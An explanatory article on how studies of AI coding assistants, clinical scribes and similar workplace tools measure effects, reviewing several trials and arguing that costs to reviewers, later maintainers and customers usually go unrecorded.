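# What studies of AI tools at work measure, and which harms they leave out

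## How does a study decide what counts as an effect?

AI tools for professional and office work draft something that a person then edits, approves or throws away. Most run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Coding assistants propose lines of code. AI scribes listen to clinical visits and draft the doctor's notes. Customer-service assistants suggest replies to employees chatting with customers, and writing tools draft emails, reports and applications. The tools have spread quickly. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on coding assistants, cites a survey in which 84% of professional developers had adopted these assistants by 2025 or wanted to.

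Employers and hospitals want to know what the tools are worth, and researchers have run studies in all four kinds of work. The main result is usually about the user, such as the percentage increase in customer problems solved per hour or the minutes saved on writing a note. But the work also affects other people, such as the person who reviews a program, another doctor who reads a note, or a customer who acts on a reply. A study can report effects on these people only if the researchers decided to record them.

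### Finding a comparison

An effect is the difference between what happened with the tool and what would have happened without it. Once people have the tool, nobody can observe the second outcome, so every study needs a substitute for it.

A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance and compares the people who receive it with a control group, who carry on as before. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes or to neither for two months. According to the trial's entry in the public registry, UCLA's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, a practical reason for randomising was that the trial ran through December, and holidays change doctors' workloads whatever software they use.

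In a staggered rollout, everyone gets the tool but on different dates, and the people still waiting serve as the comparison. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents this way and found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. If managers pick the dates, early and late groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the tool. Assigning the dates at random removes that worry. *Ambient AI for Provider Well Being*, a registered trial of an AI scribe, randomly assigns each of 66 participants to start in week 7, 13 or 19.

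A before-and-after study measures the same people twice and has no separate comparison group. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of 263 clinicians experiencing burnout fell from 51.9% before they got a scribe to 38.8% after 30 days with it. The fall may well be real, but the design can't separate the scribe's effect from that of anything else that changed that month. Only 272 of the 451 clinicians who enrolled completed both surveys, so people who gave up on the tool may be missing from the result.

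Assigning an AI tool by lottery makes it easier to trust that the tool caused a change, but even a flawless randomised trial can measure very few kinds of change.

### Choosing what to record

An outcome is anything a study measures to judge the tool's effect, and a study's outcome list is all the outcomes it reports. Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing outcomes. Across 45 studies of coding assistants, Wittig and colleagues counted 187 different measures of productivity and related things, while a typical study used about five.

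Researchers usually rank one outcome above the rest. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to a guideline for reporting randomised trials, defines this primary outcome as the one that matters most to people with a stake in the result, such as patients, clinicians and funders. Researchers should also use it to calculate how many participants they need. In the UCLA trial, the primary outcome was the change in the time a doctor spent on each note, and UCLA (2025) specified in the registry that the team would collect no patient-level information for it. That choice was reasonable because the health system wanted to pick a scribe for all its doctors. One scribe cut the time by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no detectable difference. But a trial large enough to detect a change in minutes per note can be far too small to detect a rare injury to a patient.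 According to the CONSORT guide, randomised trials usually lack both the statistical power and the follow-up to estimate harms adequately.

Researchers often cannot easily measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a more easily measured quantity that stands in for it. Telemetry, the activity data that software logs automatically, is a convenient source of proxies. For programmers, a common one is the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others review before merging them into the main program. Successful builds, in which the code is assembled into a program without failing, can stand in for good code.

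*EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Microsoft measures its own engineers' work, shows how badly a proxy can mislead. In the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20%, while 78% of developers reported feeling burned out. The count of pull requests was accurate, but a manager who relied on it alone would have concluded that everything was fine.

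Every outcome also has a follow-up window, the period after someone uses the tool during which the study keeps recording. At UCLA, the window for the primary outcome ended with the second month of the trial. Most studies of coding assistants have almost no follow-up. Wittig and colleagues classed 34 of their 45 as one-shot studies and six as long-term. A one-shot study cannot record a fault that surfaces a month later, however serious. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the term "temporal collapse" for mistaking short-term performance for lasting performance, and lists it among three recurring failures in the evaluation of generative AI.

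One participant's use of the tool can also change another participant's results, including those of people in the control group. This is called interference. Suppose half of a programming team gets an assistant and the other half has to review the extra code. The reviewers are in the control group, but the assistant has changed their work too. Most applied studies assume there is no interference. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) traces this assumption to the statistician David Cox in 1958, and Donald Rubin later built it into what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Shared software can violate it even when participants have no contact with each other. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), an experiment with video recommendations, the system pooled data across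 users, so the control group could receive part of the treatment.

### Adding up the whole effect

For a single piece of work, the whole effect is a sum:

net effect = user's time saved − other people's correction time − expected third-party harm + benefits nobody recorded

Downstream correction cost is the time or money that people other than the user spend finding and fixing faults in the tool's output, and their time is the main part. Third-party harm is a loss to someone who neither uses the tool nor chose it, such as a patient, customer, insurer or court. Expected third-party harm is the size of that loss multiplied by its probability. Both the correction cost and the harm can grow through error propagation, when people reuse an uncorrected error in later work, records or decisions. Each term is a change relative to working without the tool, so only bugs beyond those programmers would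 have written anyway count.

Take an invented case. An assistant saves a programmer 60 minutes. The reviewer needs 15 minutes more than usual to check the code, and next month a colleague spends 20 minutes repairing it. There is also a 1% risk that the code causes an outage, which would cost customers 500 minutes between them, so the expected harm is 5 minutes. In minutes, the sum is:

60 − 15 − 20 − 5 = 20

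A trial that times the programmer will show a saving of 60 minutes. That figure is correct, and the tool is still worth having, but harm to other people offsets two-thirds of the saving. The least certain number is the risk of an outage. If it were 5% instead of 1%, the expected harm from outages would be 25 minutes and the net effect would be zero. But if the true risk is 1%, a trial of 50 such tasks has about a 60% chance of including no outage.

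(The sum treats everyone's minutes as equally valuable. If the reviewer is a senior engineer and the programmer a junior one, the 15 minutes should weigh more, and for an injured patient minutes are hardly a sensible unit. An employer would probably convert everything to money, which brings in more assumptions.)

Suppose the assistant also wrote clear notes on how the code works, and the notes save 30 minutes for a new colleague who has to change the program in the spring. Nobody records this saving, but it raises the net effect from 20 minutes to 50. If the notes had saved 45 minutes, the net effect would be 65, and the trial's figure of 60 would understate the tool's benefit.

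Such benefits are plausible. *Position* (2026), which is sceptical that AI automatically raises productivity, acknowledges the concern that traditional metrics may miss better quality, lower mental load and a wider range of tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the AI software went down, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that they had learned from it. A study that timed only assisted chats would have missed this learning.

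Averages bring a different problem, because they can hide a queue. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team whose tasks wait in line for human attention. An AI-assisted task costs the team r + MR hours. Here r is the time spent reviewing the draft, M is 1 if an error escapes review and causes more work and 0 otherwise, and R is the length of that rework. So the average cost is r plus the probability of an escape times the average rework. That is the correction part of the sum above, in symbols. The average wait before anyone starts on a task is a different quantity:

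W = λq / [2C(C − λm)]

The symbol λ stands for the number of tasks arriving per hour, C for the team's capacity, m for the average time per task, and q for the average of the *squared* time per task. Squaring gives rare, long repairs much more weight. In a made-up example, capacity is 1 and 0.8 tasks arrive per hour. By hand, every task takes exactly one hour, and the average wait is 2 hours. With AI, review takes half an hour, but one task in twenty comes back for 8 hours of rework. The average time per task falls by 10%, to 54 minutes, but the average wait rises to 5.5 hours.

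Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. It doesn't always appear, because if the team was already close to overload, even a modest average saving can shorten the queue a lot. They derive the wedge from a model, so how often real workplaces meet its conditions is an open question. The model also counts only the team's own attention, so a customer's loss counts only if the customer complains and someone has to deal with the complaint.

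### The audit grid

Sorting a study's outcomes by who bears them shows which effects the study covers. Mondal and Bhardwaj do something similar for an imaginary company deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. They separate senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and end users, where a standard evaluation would have a single "developer".

The audit grid is coarser, so that it fits a clinic as well as a software firm. Its rows are the user, colleagues, the customer or patient, and outsiders such as insurers and courts. Each row gets one of three entries. "Measured" means that the study recorded an outcome for that group directly, for instance from logs or medical records. "Self-report only" means that the evidence consists of what people answered when someone asked them, including what users believe about the effect on others. "Not reported"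 means that the publication gives no outcome for the group. For the invented trial above, before the helpful notes come in, the grid looks like this:

| Who | What happened | Minutes | Entry in the grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Finished sooner | +60 | Measured |
| Colleagues | Longer review, later repair | −35 | Not reported |
| Customer | 1% risk of an outage | −5 | Not reported |
| Outsiders | Nothing | 0 | Not reported |

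Self-reports get their own entry because they can differ widely from the logs. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the logs showed an average of 13.6 minutes a day saved on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most clinicians reported saving hours a week. Some of that gap may arise because the survey covered all participants and the log analysis covered only the heavy users. In coding research, Wittig and colleagues found that 71% of results based on perception were positive, against 55% of those based on objective measures. Wording also contributes, because a developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse. The entry is not in itself a criticism, since burnout and satisfaction can hardly be measured without asking people.

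An organisation may measure an outcome internally without reporting it in a study. Houck and colleagues describe how Microsoft tracks the number of pull requests its teams complete per incident and the time they take to contain each incident, but a company with such figures doesn't have to include them in a paper about a coding tool. The first paper on UCLA's scribe trial concentrated on the doctors, although patients were filling in routine surveys about their visits throughout. In January 2026 the health system registered a second analysis, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), which uses those surveys to compare how patients rated doctors with and without a scribe. Outcomes also change between plan and publication. The CONSORT guide cites a comparison of 102 randomised trials with their protocols, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at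 least one primary outcome.

An empty row in the table, like the one for outsiders, can hide a harm, a benefit or no effect at all. Brynjolfsson et al. measured issues resolved per hour, but they also examined what customers wrote in the chats. Customers were more polite to agents who had the assistant and asked to speak to a manager less often, which presumably saved managers some time. Without the chat analysis, the row for colleagues would have been empty, and a reader who assumed the worst would have mistaken an apparent benefit for a harm.

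## What do trials of coding assistants measure?

The most repeated figure about AI coding assistants, a 55.8% saving in time, comes from one short exercise. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and asked each to write the same small web server in JavaScript. They assigned 45 to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a person typed, and left the other 50 to work as usual. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161. The 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from 21% to 89%, so Copilot clearly saved time on this task, but how much is uncertain.

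Each programmer was timed from receiving a copy of the project until the code first passed twelve automatic tests, which the programmer could read in advance. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 after two and a half hours. The instructions described the program as a toy that did not have to handle real network traffic. No colleague would later review or repair the code, so it made sense to stop as soon as the tests passed.

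Besides time, Peng and colleagues measured three outcomes. The share of people who completed the task was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, a gap that could easily be chance. Participants also estimated how much Copilot sped up their work (or would have) and gave the highest monthly price at which they would want to hear about the product. All of these outcomes concern the user. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine code quality, which could improve if Copilot suggested better code than the programmer would have written, or suffer if the programmer paid less attention.

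That was a reasonable way to get a precise measurement, but people then used the number far outside its setting. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that it was the most repeated productivity figure in all the material it covered. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated a time saving of about 21%, again with a wide interval. They warned that a laboratory result from the summer of 2024 might not apply to other tools or later years.

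### Counting pull requests at three companies

In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers to help decide how widely to adopt it. These trials measured work in real jobs rather than in a timed exercise. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the data in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Their main result is that developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week, with each pull request counted as a task.

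The percentages below are changes relative to the average before the experiment, with standard errors in brackets. As a rule of thumb, the true value probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code.

| Outcome | Microsoft | Accenture | Third company | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | +27% (13) | +18% (19) | +54% (43) | +26% (10) |
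| Commits | +18% (11) | −4% (22) | No data | +14% (10) |
| Builds | +23% (14) | +92% (27) | No data | +38% (13) |
| Share of builds that succeed | −1% (4) | −17% (7) | No data | −6% (4) |

The combined gain in pull requests could plausibly be as low as about 6% or as high as 46%. The range is wide, even with 4,867 developers, because output varies widely from week to week and many developers complete no pull requests in a given week. Cui and colleagues also describe an earlier Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after large layoffs. Pull requests fell by an estimated 39% in that experiment, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including it would lower the combined gain to 21%.

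The 26% is also an effect on people who took up the tool because of the offer. At Microsoft only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, until reminder emails raised the figure to 42.5%. Before the control groups got access, merely being offered Copilot went with about 5% more pull requests at Microsoft and Accenture, too small an effect to distinguish from zero. A manager who expects 26% from buying licences is therefore assuming that everyone will use them, and will gain as much as these early users did. (Cui and colleagues think the larger figure may still be the better guide, because adoption has risen so quickly since.)

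Pull requests are a fairly good unit to count. Professional programmers already divide their work into them, and every pull request at Microsoft must pass automated checks and get at least one colleague's approval before it enters the main program. Companies differ in how much work goes into a pull request, but Cui and colleagues compare developers within the same company, where they expect shared norms to keep that amount roughly stable.

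Once code is easier to write, people may change how they divide work into pull requests, and an assistant could lead them to split the same work into more pieces. Comparing people within one company would not remove this distortion, because only the group with the tool would do this. At Microsoft, the researchers knew how many files each pull request changed and used that number to adjust another measure, but they report no result for the size of pull requests.

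### Does a successful build mean good code?

More output is worth less if the code is worse. In October 2024, Cui and colleagues used the build success rate as evidence of code quality. Building catches code that cannot run at all, and it applies the same standard to everyone without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Research* (2024), a company post about Copilot at Accenture, GitHub similarly argues that the share of pull requests that colleagues merge shows quality as a coworker sees it, and that automated builds add a check against fixed criteria.

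Tornhill (2024), in *Coding on AI*, objected that a successful build does not show whether people can understand, maintain or adapt the code. He founded CodeScene, which makes code analysis tools, so he has a commercial interest in other measures of quality. But he is right about builds, because a tangled program can build as smoothly as a clear one and still be harder for someone to change later.

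Even as a narrow measure, the number of successful builds can mislead, because it can rise while a smaller share of builds succeeds. GitHub reported 84% more successful builds at Accenture, but that is hardly evidence of better code. In the 2025 paper, builds at Accenture rose by 92% while the share that succeeded fell by 17%. Suppose a team used to run 100 builds, of which 51 succeeded. With those changes, it would run 192 builds, of which about 81 would succeed and 111 would fail. Successful builds would rise by more than half, and failed builds would more than double. More failed builds need not be bad, since a failed build is an easy way to find a mistake, and Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may simply have been using more trial and error.

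The 2025 paper partly answers Tornhill with evidence from code review at Microsoft. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request clearly rose, by about 10%. There was no detectable change in comments per pull request, conflicts with other people's changes, or hours from submission to merging. Cui and colleagues conclude that they found no sign of worse code at Microsoft, but warn that the estimates are noisy.

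Approval by a colleague is better evidence of quality than a successful build, but it doesn't show how much time the review took. The hours from submission to merging mostly measure waiting, since a pull request can sit for two days before someone spends ten minutes on it. If the number of pull requests rises by a quarter and each takes as long to review as before, colleagues spend a quarter more time reviewing. At Accenture, and for 616 of the developers at Microsoft, the companies assigned Copilot person by person instead of by team. Reviewing the extra code could therefore have slowed down developers in the control group and made the tool look better than it is. The paper has no data on whether this happened.

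### Asking other programmers to read the code

GitHub later ran a trial on code quality. It recruited experienced Python programmers to write part of a website for fictional restaurant reviews, and received 202 valid submissions, 104 from people with Copilot. People with Copilot were 53% more likely to pass all ten automated tests. Then 25 of the programmers reviewed submissions without knowing which ones came from Copilot users. They found one error per 18.2 lines in the Copilot group's code and one per 16.0 lines in the other group's, and were 5% more likely to approve the Copilot group's work. They also rated the Copilot group's code 2% to 4% higher for readability, reliability, maintainability and conciseness.

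Blind review is a strength of this trial, the only one of these in which people other than the author judged the code without knowing how it was written. But GitHub used "error" in an unusual sense, counting faults that make code harder to understand, such as unclear names, overlong lines and missing documentation, and excluding faults that stop the program from working as intended. The ten tests checked whether the code worked, but only for the behaviour that someone had thought to test.

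GitHub says that each submission had at least ten reviewers, but it reports a total of 1,293 reviews, which is enough for at most 129 of the 202 submissions. It doesn't explain in the post how it chose them. The reviewers were also rating code written for an exercise. GitHub suggests that fewer readability errors would save teams time, which is plausible, but it doesn't report how long the reviews took or what happened when anyone tried to change the code.

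### Fixing the tasks before anyone has the tool

If an assistant can change what counts as a task, one remedy is to define the tasks first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects, software whose code anyone can read. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

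With AI, the work took 19% longer. The programmers had expected it to take 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. They forecast fairly accurately which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how much AI would help. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, programmers instead underestimated the benefit, putting the gain at 35% when the measured saving was 55.8%. So no simple correction, such as halving whatever users report, would work for both studies.

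Becker and colleagues also found that the tasks done with AI produced 47% more lines of code per hour the work was *expected* to take. Measured by lines of code, AI would have appeared to raise productivity considerably, even though the work took longer with it. Some of the extra code may have been useful, such as additional tests or a more complete feature, and the programmers disagreed about whether AI had widened the scope of their tasks.

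The trial's main outcome was the time each programmer reported spending, including time spent after review on changes the reviewer had asked for. It is the only trial here whose main result includes some of the time spent on corrections. The time spent after review differed little between the two conditions, and the quality of the pull requests looked similar, which is some evidence that AI did not make the code sent to reviewers much worse. The trial's main outcome leaves out the reviewers' own hours and anything that happened after the code entered the project, although the researchers note that these projects have strict standards and that merged code rarely contains mistakes.

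The slowdown is out of date as evidence about current tools. The programmers used models from early 2025 on large projects they knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues cautioned at the time that newer models or less familiar code could produce a speedup.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low.

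The trial ran into trouble because too many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, even at $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves. (The first trial had paid $150, and METR thinks the cut also put people off.) Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose AI cuts half of a programmer's tasks from 20 hours each to 2 and makes no difference to the others. If the programmer submits only the others, even a perfectly randomised trial will find no effect.

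Measuring time had become harder too. Some programmers did other work while an AI agent (a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself) ran in the background, and they struggled to say how long the agent's task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished if they were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others said the finished work differed with AI, for example in how much they documented or tested it, and completion times don't capture that possible benefit or drawback. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Refusing paid work to keep using AI shows that people value it, but is poor evidence of time saved, because the first group was so wrong about speed. Part of the attraction may be that the work feels easier.

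### What trials of newer tools add

Tornhill also worried that programmers would finish tasks quickly without understanding what the code did. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this on 54 computer science students, who built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. They compared an agent that edited the student's code directly with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered twelve questions about their own program and tried to extend it with only the chatbot to help.

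Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap conventionally considered large. They did slightly better on the extension task, apparently because they had better code to start from. Once Balepur and colleagues accounted for the better starting code, the agent group did worse, but the students in it still preferred the agent.

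The study covers only students working on one small program, and it compares two ways of using AI, so it doesn't show how either compares with using no AI. Still, a trial that ended with the first task would have recorded only a success. The user's understanding of the code also matters to colleagues, who may need the user to explain it or help fix it.

A far larger trial took place in August 2026. According to its registration, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to no AI, weaker AI or stronger AI for one day of programming. They expected about 5,000 to attend. The primary outcome is a score based on automatic tests that participants cannot see, so writing code just to pass the tests is harder than it was in Peng and colleagues' exercise. The researchers removed any task that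 the strongest model could solve at the first attempt, so the results, which they have not yet posted, will concern work that still needs a person. Because the trial lasted one day, the score cannot include later repairs to the code.

Companies still judge agents by counts similar to those they used for autocomplete. Microsoft (2026) reported that its coding agent opened 878 pull requests in one major project between May 2025 and March 2026. People merged 535 and closed 253 without merging, so the agent's merge rate was 68% among decided pull requests, compared with 87% for Microsoft's own programmers. The comparison was not randomised, and people may have given the agent different kinds of work. The merge rate also does not include the time people spent reading the 253 rejected pull requests.

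### The pattern across 45 studies

These trials are better than most of the literature. Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, most of them one-shot, and only 12 included an experiment. Time was the most common category of measure, with 84 of the 418 uses the reviewers counted, compared with 43 for code quality.

Wittig and colleagues also sorted 167 results from the studies that set out to measure productivity. The first two rows below divide the results by source, either people's perceptions or objective data. The other three divide the same results by how the study reported them.

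| Kind of result | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptions | 64 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Objective data | 42 | 11 | 23 | 1 |
| Authors' description of a tendency | 44 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Shares of respondents | 21 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Statistical test | 41 | 10 | 24 | 1 |

When authors described a tendency in words, 81% of results were positive, compared with 54% when they ran a statistical test. Part of that gap arises because the reviewers classed a test result as positive only if it was statistically significant, so a small study of a useful tool could easily be classed as neutral. Several results can also come from one paper. The table therefore doesn't show how large the effects are, but it suggests that a reader who relies on impressions will get a more favorable picture than one who relies on tests.

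Programmers can also report being satisfied with a tool that they say saves them little time. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, surveyed almost 3,000 programmers at the bank BNY Mellon. Of those who answered, 86% were satisfied with Copilot, while about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. In interviews, programmers said a fair assessment should also include factors such as how easy the code is for colleagues to review, whether people keep their technical expertise, and whether they feel responsible for the work. Wittig and colleagues found only two or three results on collaboration in the productivity studies.

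### The grid, filled in

The audit grid has one row for each trial with published results. Approvals, comments and readability ratings count as "Measured" for colleagues because they record how other programmers responded to the code, but no trial in the table reports how long a reviewer spent. METR's programmers timed themselves, which falls somewhere between a log and a survey answer. Screen recordings allowed some checking in the 2025 trial, so I think "Self-report only" would be too strict for it, and I use that entry only for the 2026 trial.

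The blanks for customers and outsiders mean different things. Peng and colleagues, GitHub, and Balepur and colleagues used exercises, so the code never went into service and could not hurt a customer. At the three companies and in METR's trials, the code was for software that other people use, so faults and improvements could both reach them, but evidence about releases and later maintenance has to come from other studies.

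| Trial | User | Colleagues | Customer | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | Measured: time, completion | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cui and colleagues | Measured: pull requests, commits, builds | Measured at Microsoft only: approvals, comments | Not reported | Not reported |
| GitHub, quality trial | Measured: tests passed | Measured: blind ratings, approval | Not reported | Not reported |
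| Becker and colleagues | Measured: time, including changes after review | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| METR, second trial | Self-report only: time | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Balepur and colleagues | Measured: accuracy, time, understanding | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

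## Does AI-assisted code cost other people more later?

People often keep changing a program for years, and the person making a change may never have met whoever wrote the code. If an AI assistant writes code that is hard to understand, the person who changes it later has to spend extra hours working it out.

### Handing the code to a stranger

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily programmers could extend code that others had changed with or without AI. Its 151 participants, 95% of them professional programmers, were split into two phases. In the first, 76 people added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. About half used assistants such as GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and the rest used no AI. In the second, 75 other programmers each received one of the finished versions and extended it again. None of them could use AI, so their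 results depended on how easily a person could work with the code.

In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned the versions of the code, which should balance the skills of the people who inherited them. In the first phase, they let programmers use AI if they preferred it instead of assigning it at random, because people are less likely to cheat when they can work the way they like. The AI group therefore included more Java beginners, so the experiment compares code written by two somewhat different groups of programmers.

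| Second-phase outcome | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| CodeHealth score, 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Code covered by automatic tests | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Self-rated productivity, 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

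CodeHealth is an automatic score that falls when code contains patterns people find hard to follow. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth. None of the four differences is statistically significant, and Borg and colleagues report no consistent sign of harm to the next developer.

That is reassuring, but the time estimate is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. The interval runs from 90 minutes saved to 38 minutes lost, and a 38-minute loss would add 22% to the median time without AI. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which they calculated gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half the participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

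A second analysis, starting from a neutral assumption about AI, estimated a 76% probability that code from habitual AI users helped the next person work faster. With a pessimistic starting assumption, the probability fell to just under 40%, which suggests the data provide only weak evidence either way.

The code also had to pass a set of acceptance tests before anyone else worked on it. Real teams do something similar, but it meant that nobody in the second phase had to fix a program that failed those tests. This requirement probably did not favour either group much, since 20 people assigned to use AI and 23 assigned to work without it started the first task but never submitted a valid solution.

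The bigger limitation is that the job was small. The original application had about 2,500 lines, and some people found the second task trivial. In a large program, much of the difficulty lies in how the parts fit together. Small compromises can also accumulate over hundreds of changes, which Borg and colleagues could not measure because they observed only one handover.

They did notice that four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. One of them added 10,788 lines, roughly 90% of which were comments, tests and a large styling library. Such large additions were unusual, and the median AI user added fewer lines than the median person without AI. But while someone making a single change can ignore thousands of surplus lines, a team that keeps the program for ten years may have to maintain them.

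### Projects that adopted Cursor

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor whose AI agent can change many files at once. They could observe about six months of work after adoption. They found 806 projects on GitHub that contained Cursor's settings files, and dated each project's adoption to the appearance of the first one. For comparison, they selected 1,380 projects without these files that had similar recent activity and used the same programming languages.

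The Cursor study uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. If warnings rise from 100 to 150 in projects that adopt Cursor and from 100 to 120 in the comparison projects, the estimated effect is 50 − 20 = 30 warnings. This method works if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor, and their trends before adoption were consistent with that. But those trends can't rule out the possibility that a team adopted Cursor because it was about to build something large and complicated.

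The researchers measured code quality with SonarQube, a program that scans code for possible problems. They counted its warnings about reliability, maintainability and security, and recorded the share of duplicated lines. They also recorded its cognitive complexity score, which estimates how hard the code is for a person to follow.

In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain had disappeared after two months. On average, projects had 30% more warnings after adoption and their code was 42% more complex, and neither increase had faded after six months. Code duplication did not clearly change.

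The decline in these quality measures lasted, but much of it came from having more code. Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project, and both tend to rise as a project grows, whoever writes the code. In another analysis that accounted more fully for growth, He and colleagues found no detectable effect of Cursor on warnings and about 9% more complexity. That 9% is better evidence than the raw totals that Cursor made code harder to understand. The rest of the increase mostly reflects the ordinary upkeep of a bigger program, which may be worthwhile if the program also does more.

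Messy code alone may not explain why the early gain in speed faded. Hao He and colleagues found that complexity and warnings slow later work, but they estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300%, or warnings by about 500%, to cancel the whole benefit of Cursor. They suspect that many people tried the tool, became frustrated and used it less. A settings file shows that somebody set Cursor up, but it is little evidence of whether anyone was still using it in month four.

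These results also don't show that the extra work fell on other people. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, and at least a quarter had no more than one. In a project with one programmer, that programmer has to deal with the tangled code, and a longer study of tool users would capture the extra work. Nobody timed the repairs, so warnings and complexity are proxies for the effort of fixing the code. The data end in August 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

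### Why gains shrink before software reaches users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers from writing code to releasing software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. This makes it less likely that the comparison group was using the same tools without the researchers knowing.

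The study covered autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, compared with each developer's earlier average. "Projects" means the number of separate projects a person worked on in a week. A release is a packaged version of the software that is ready for use.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside | Agents alone | All three together |
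| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not applicable | 1.3 times |

The figures may be somewhat too high, because people tend to adopt tools when they are busy. Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits, which is still far below the 109% for agents working alongside people. The percentages are also averages of individual changes, so a person who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. Less active developers gained the most, so total output rose by less than the averages in the table.

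To explain the shrinking gains, the researchers model software production as a chain. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. If output at one stage is G times its old level and the human work at the next stage stays fixed, output there becomes:

G′ = [θG^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Theta (θ) describes how strongly a stage depends on what arrives from the stage before, and sigma (σ) describes how easily extra incoming work can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues chose the values that best fitted the results for autocomplete, 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ (so ρ is −3). A σ well below 1 means extra code is a poor substitute for someone's attention.

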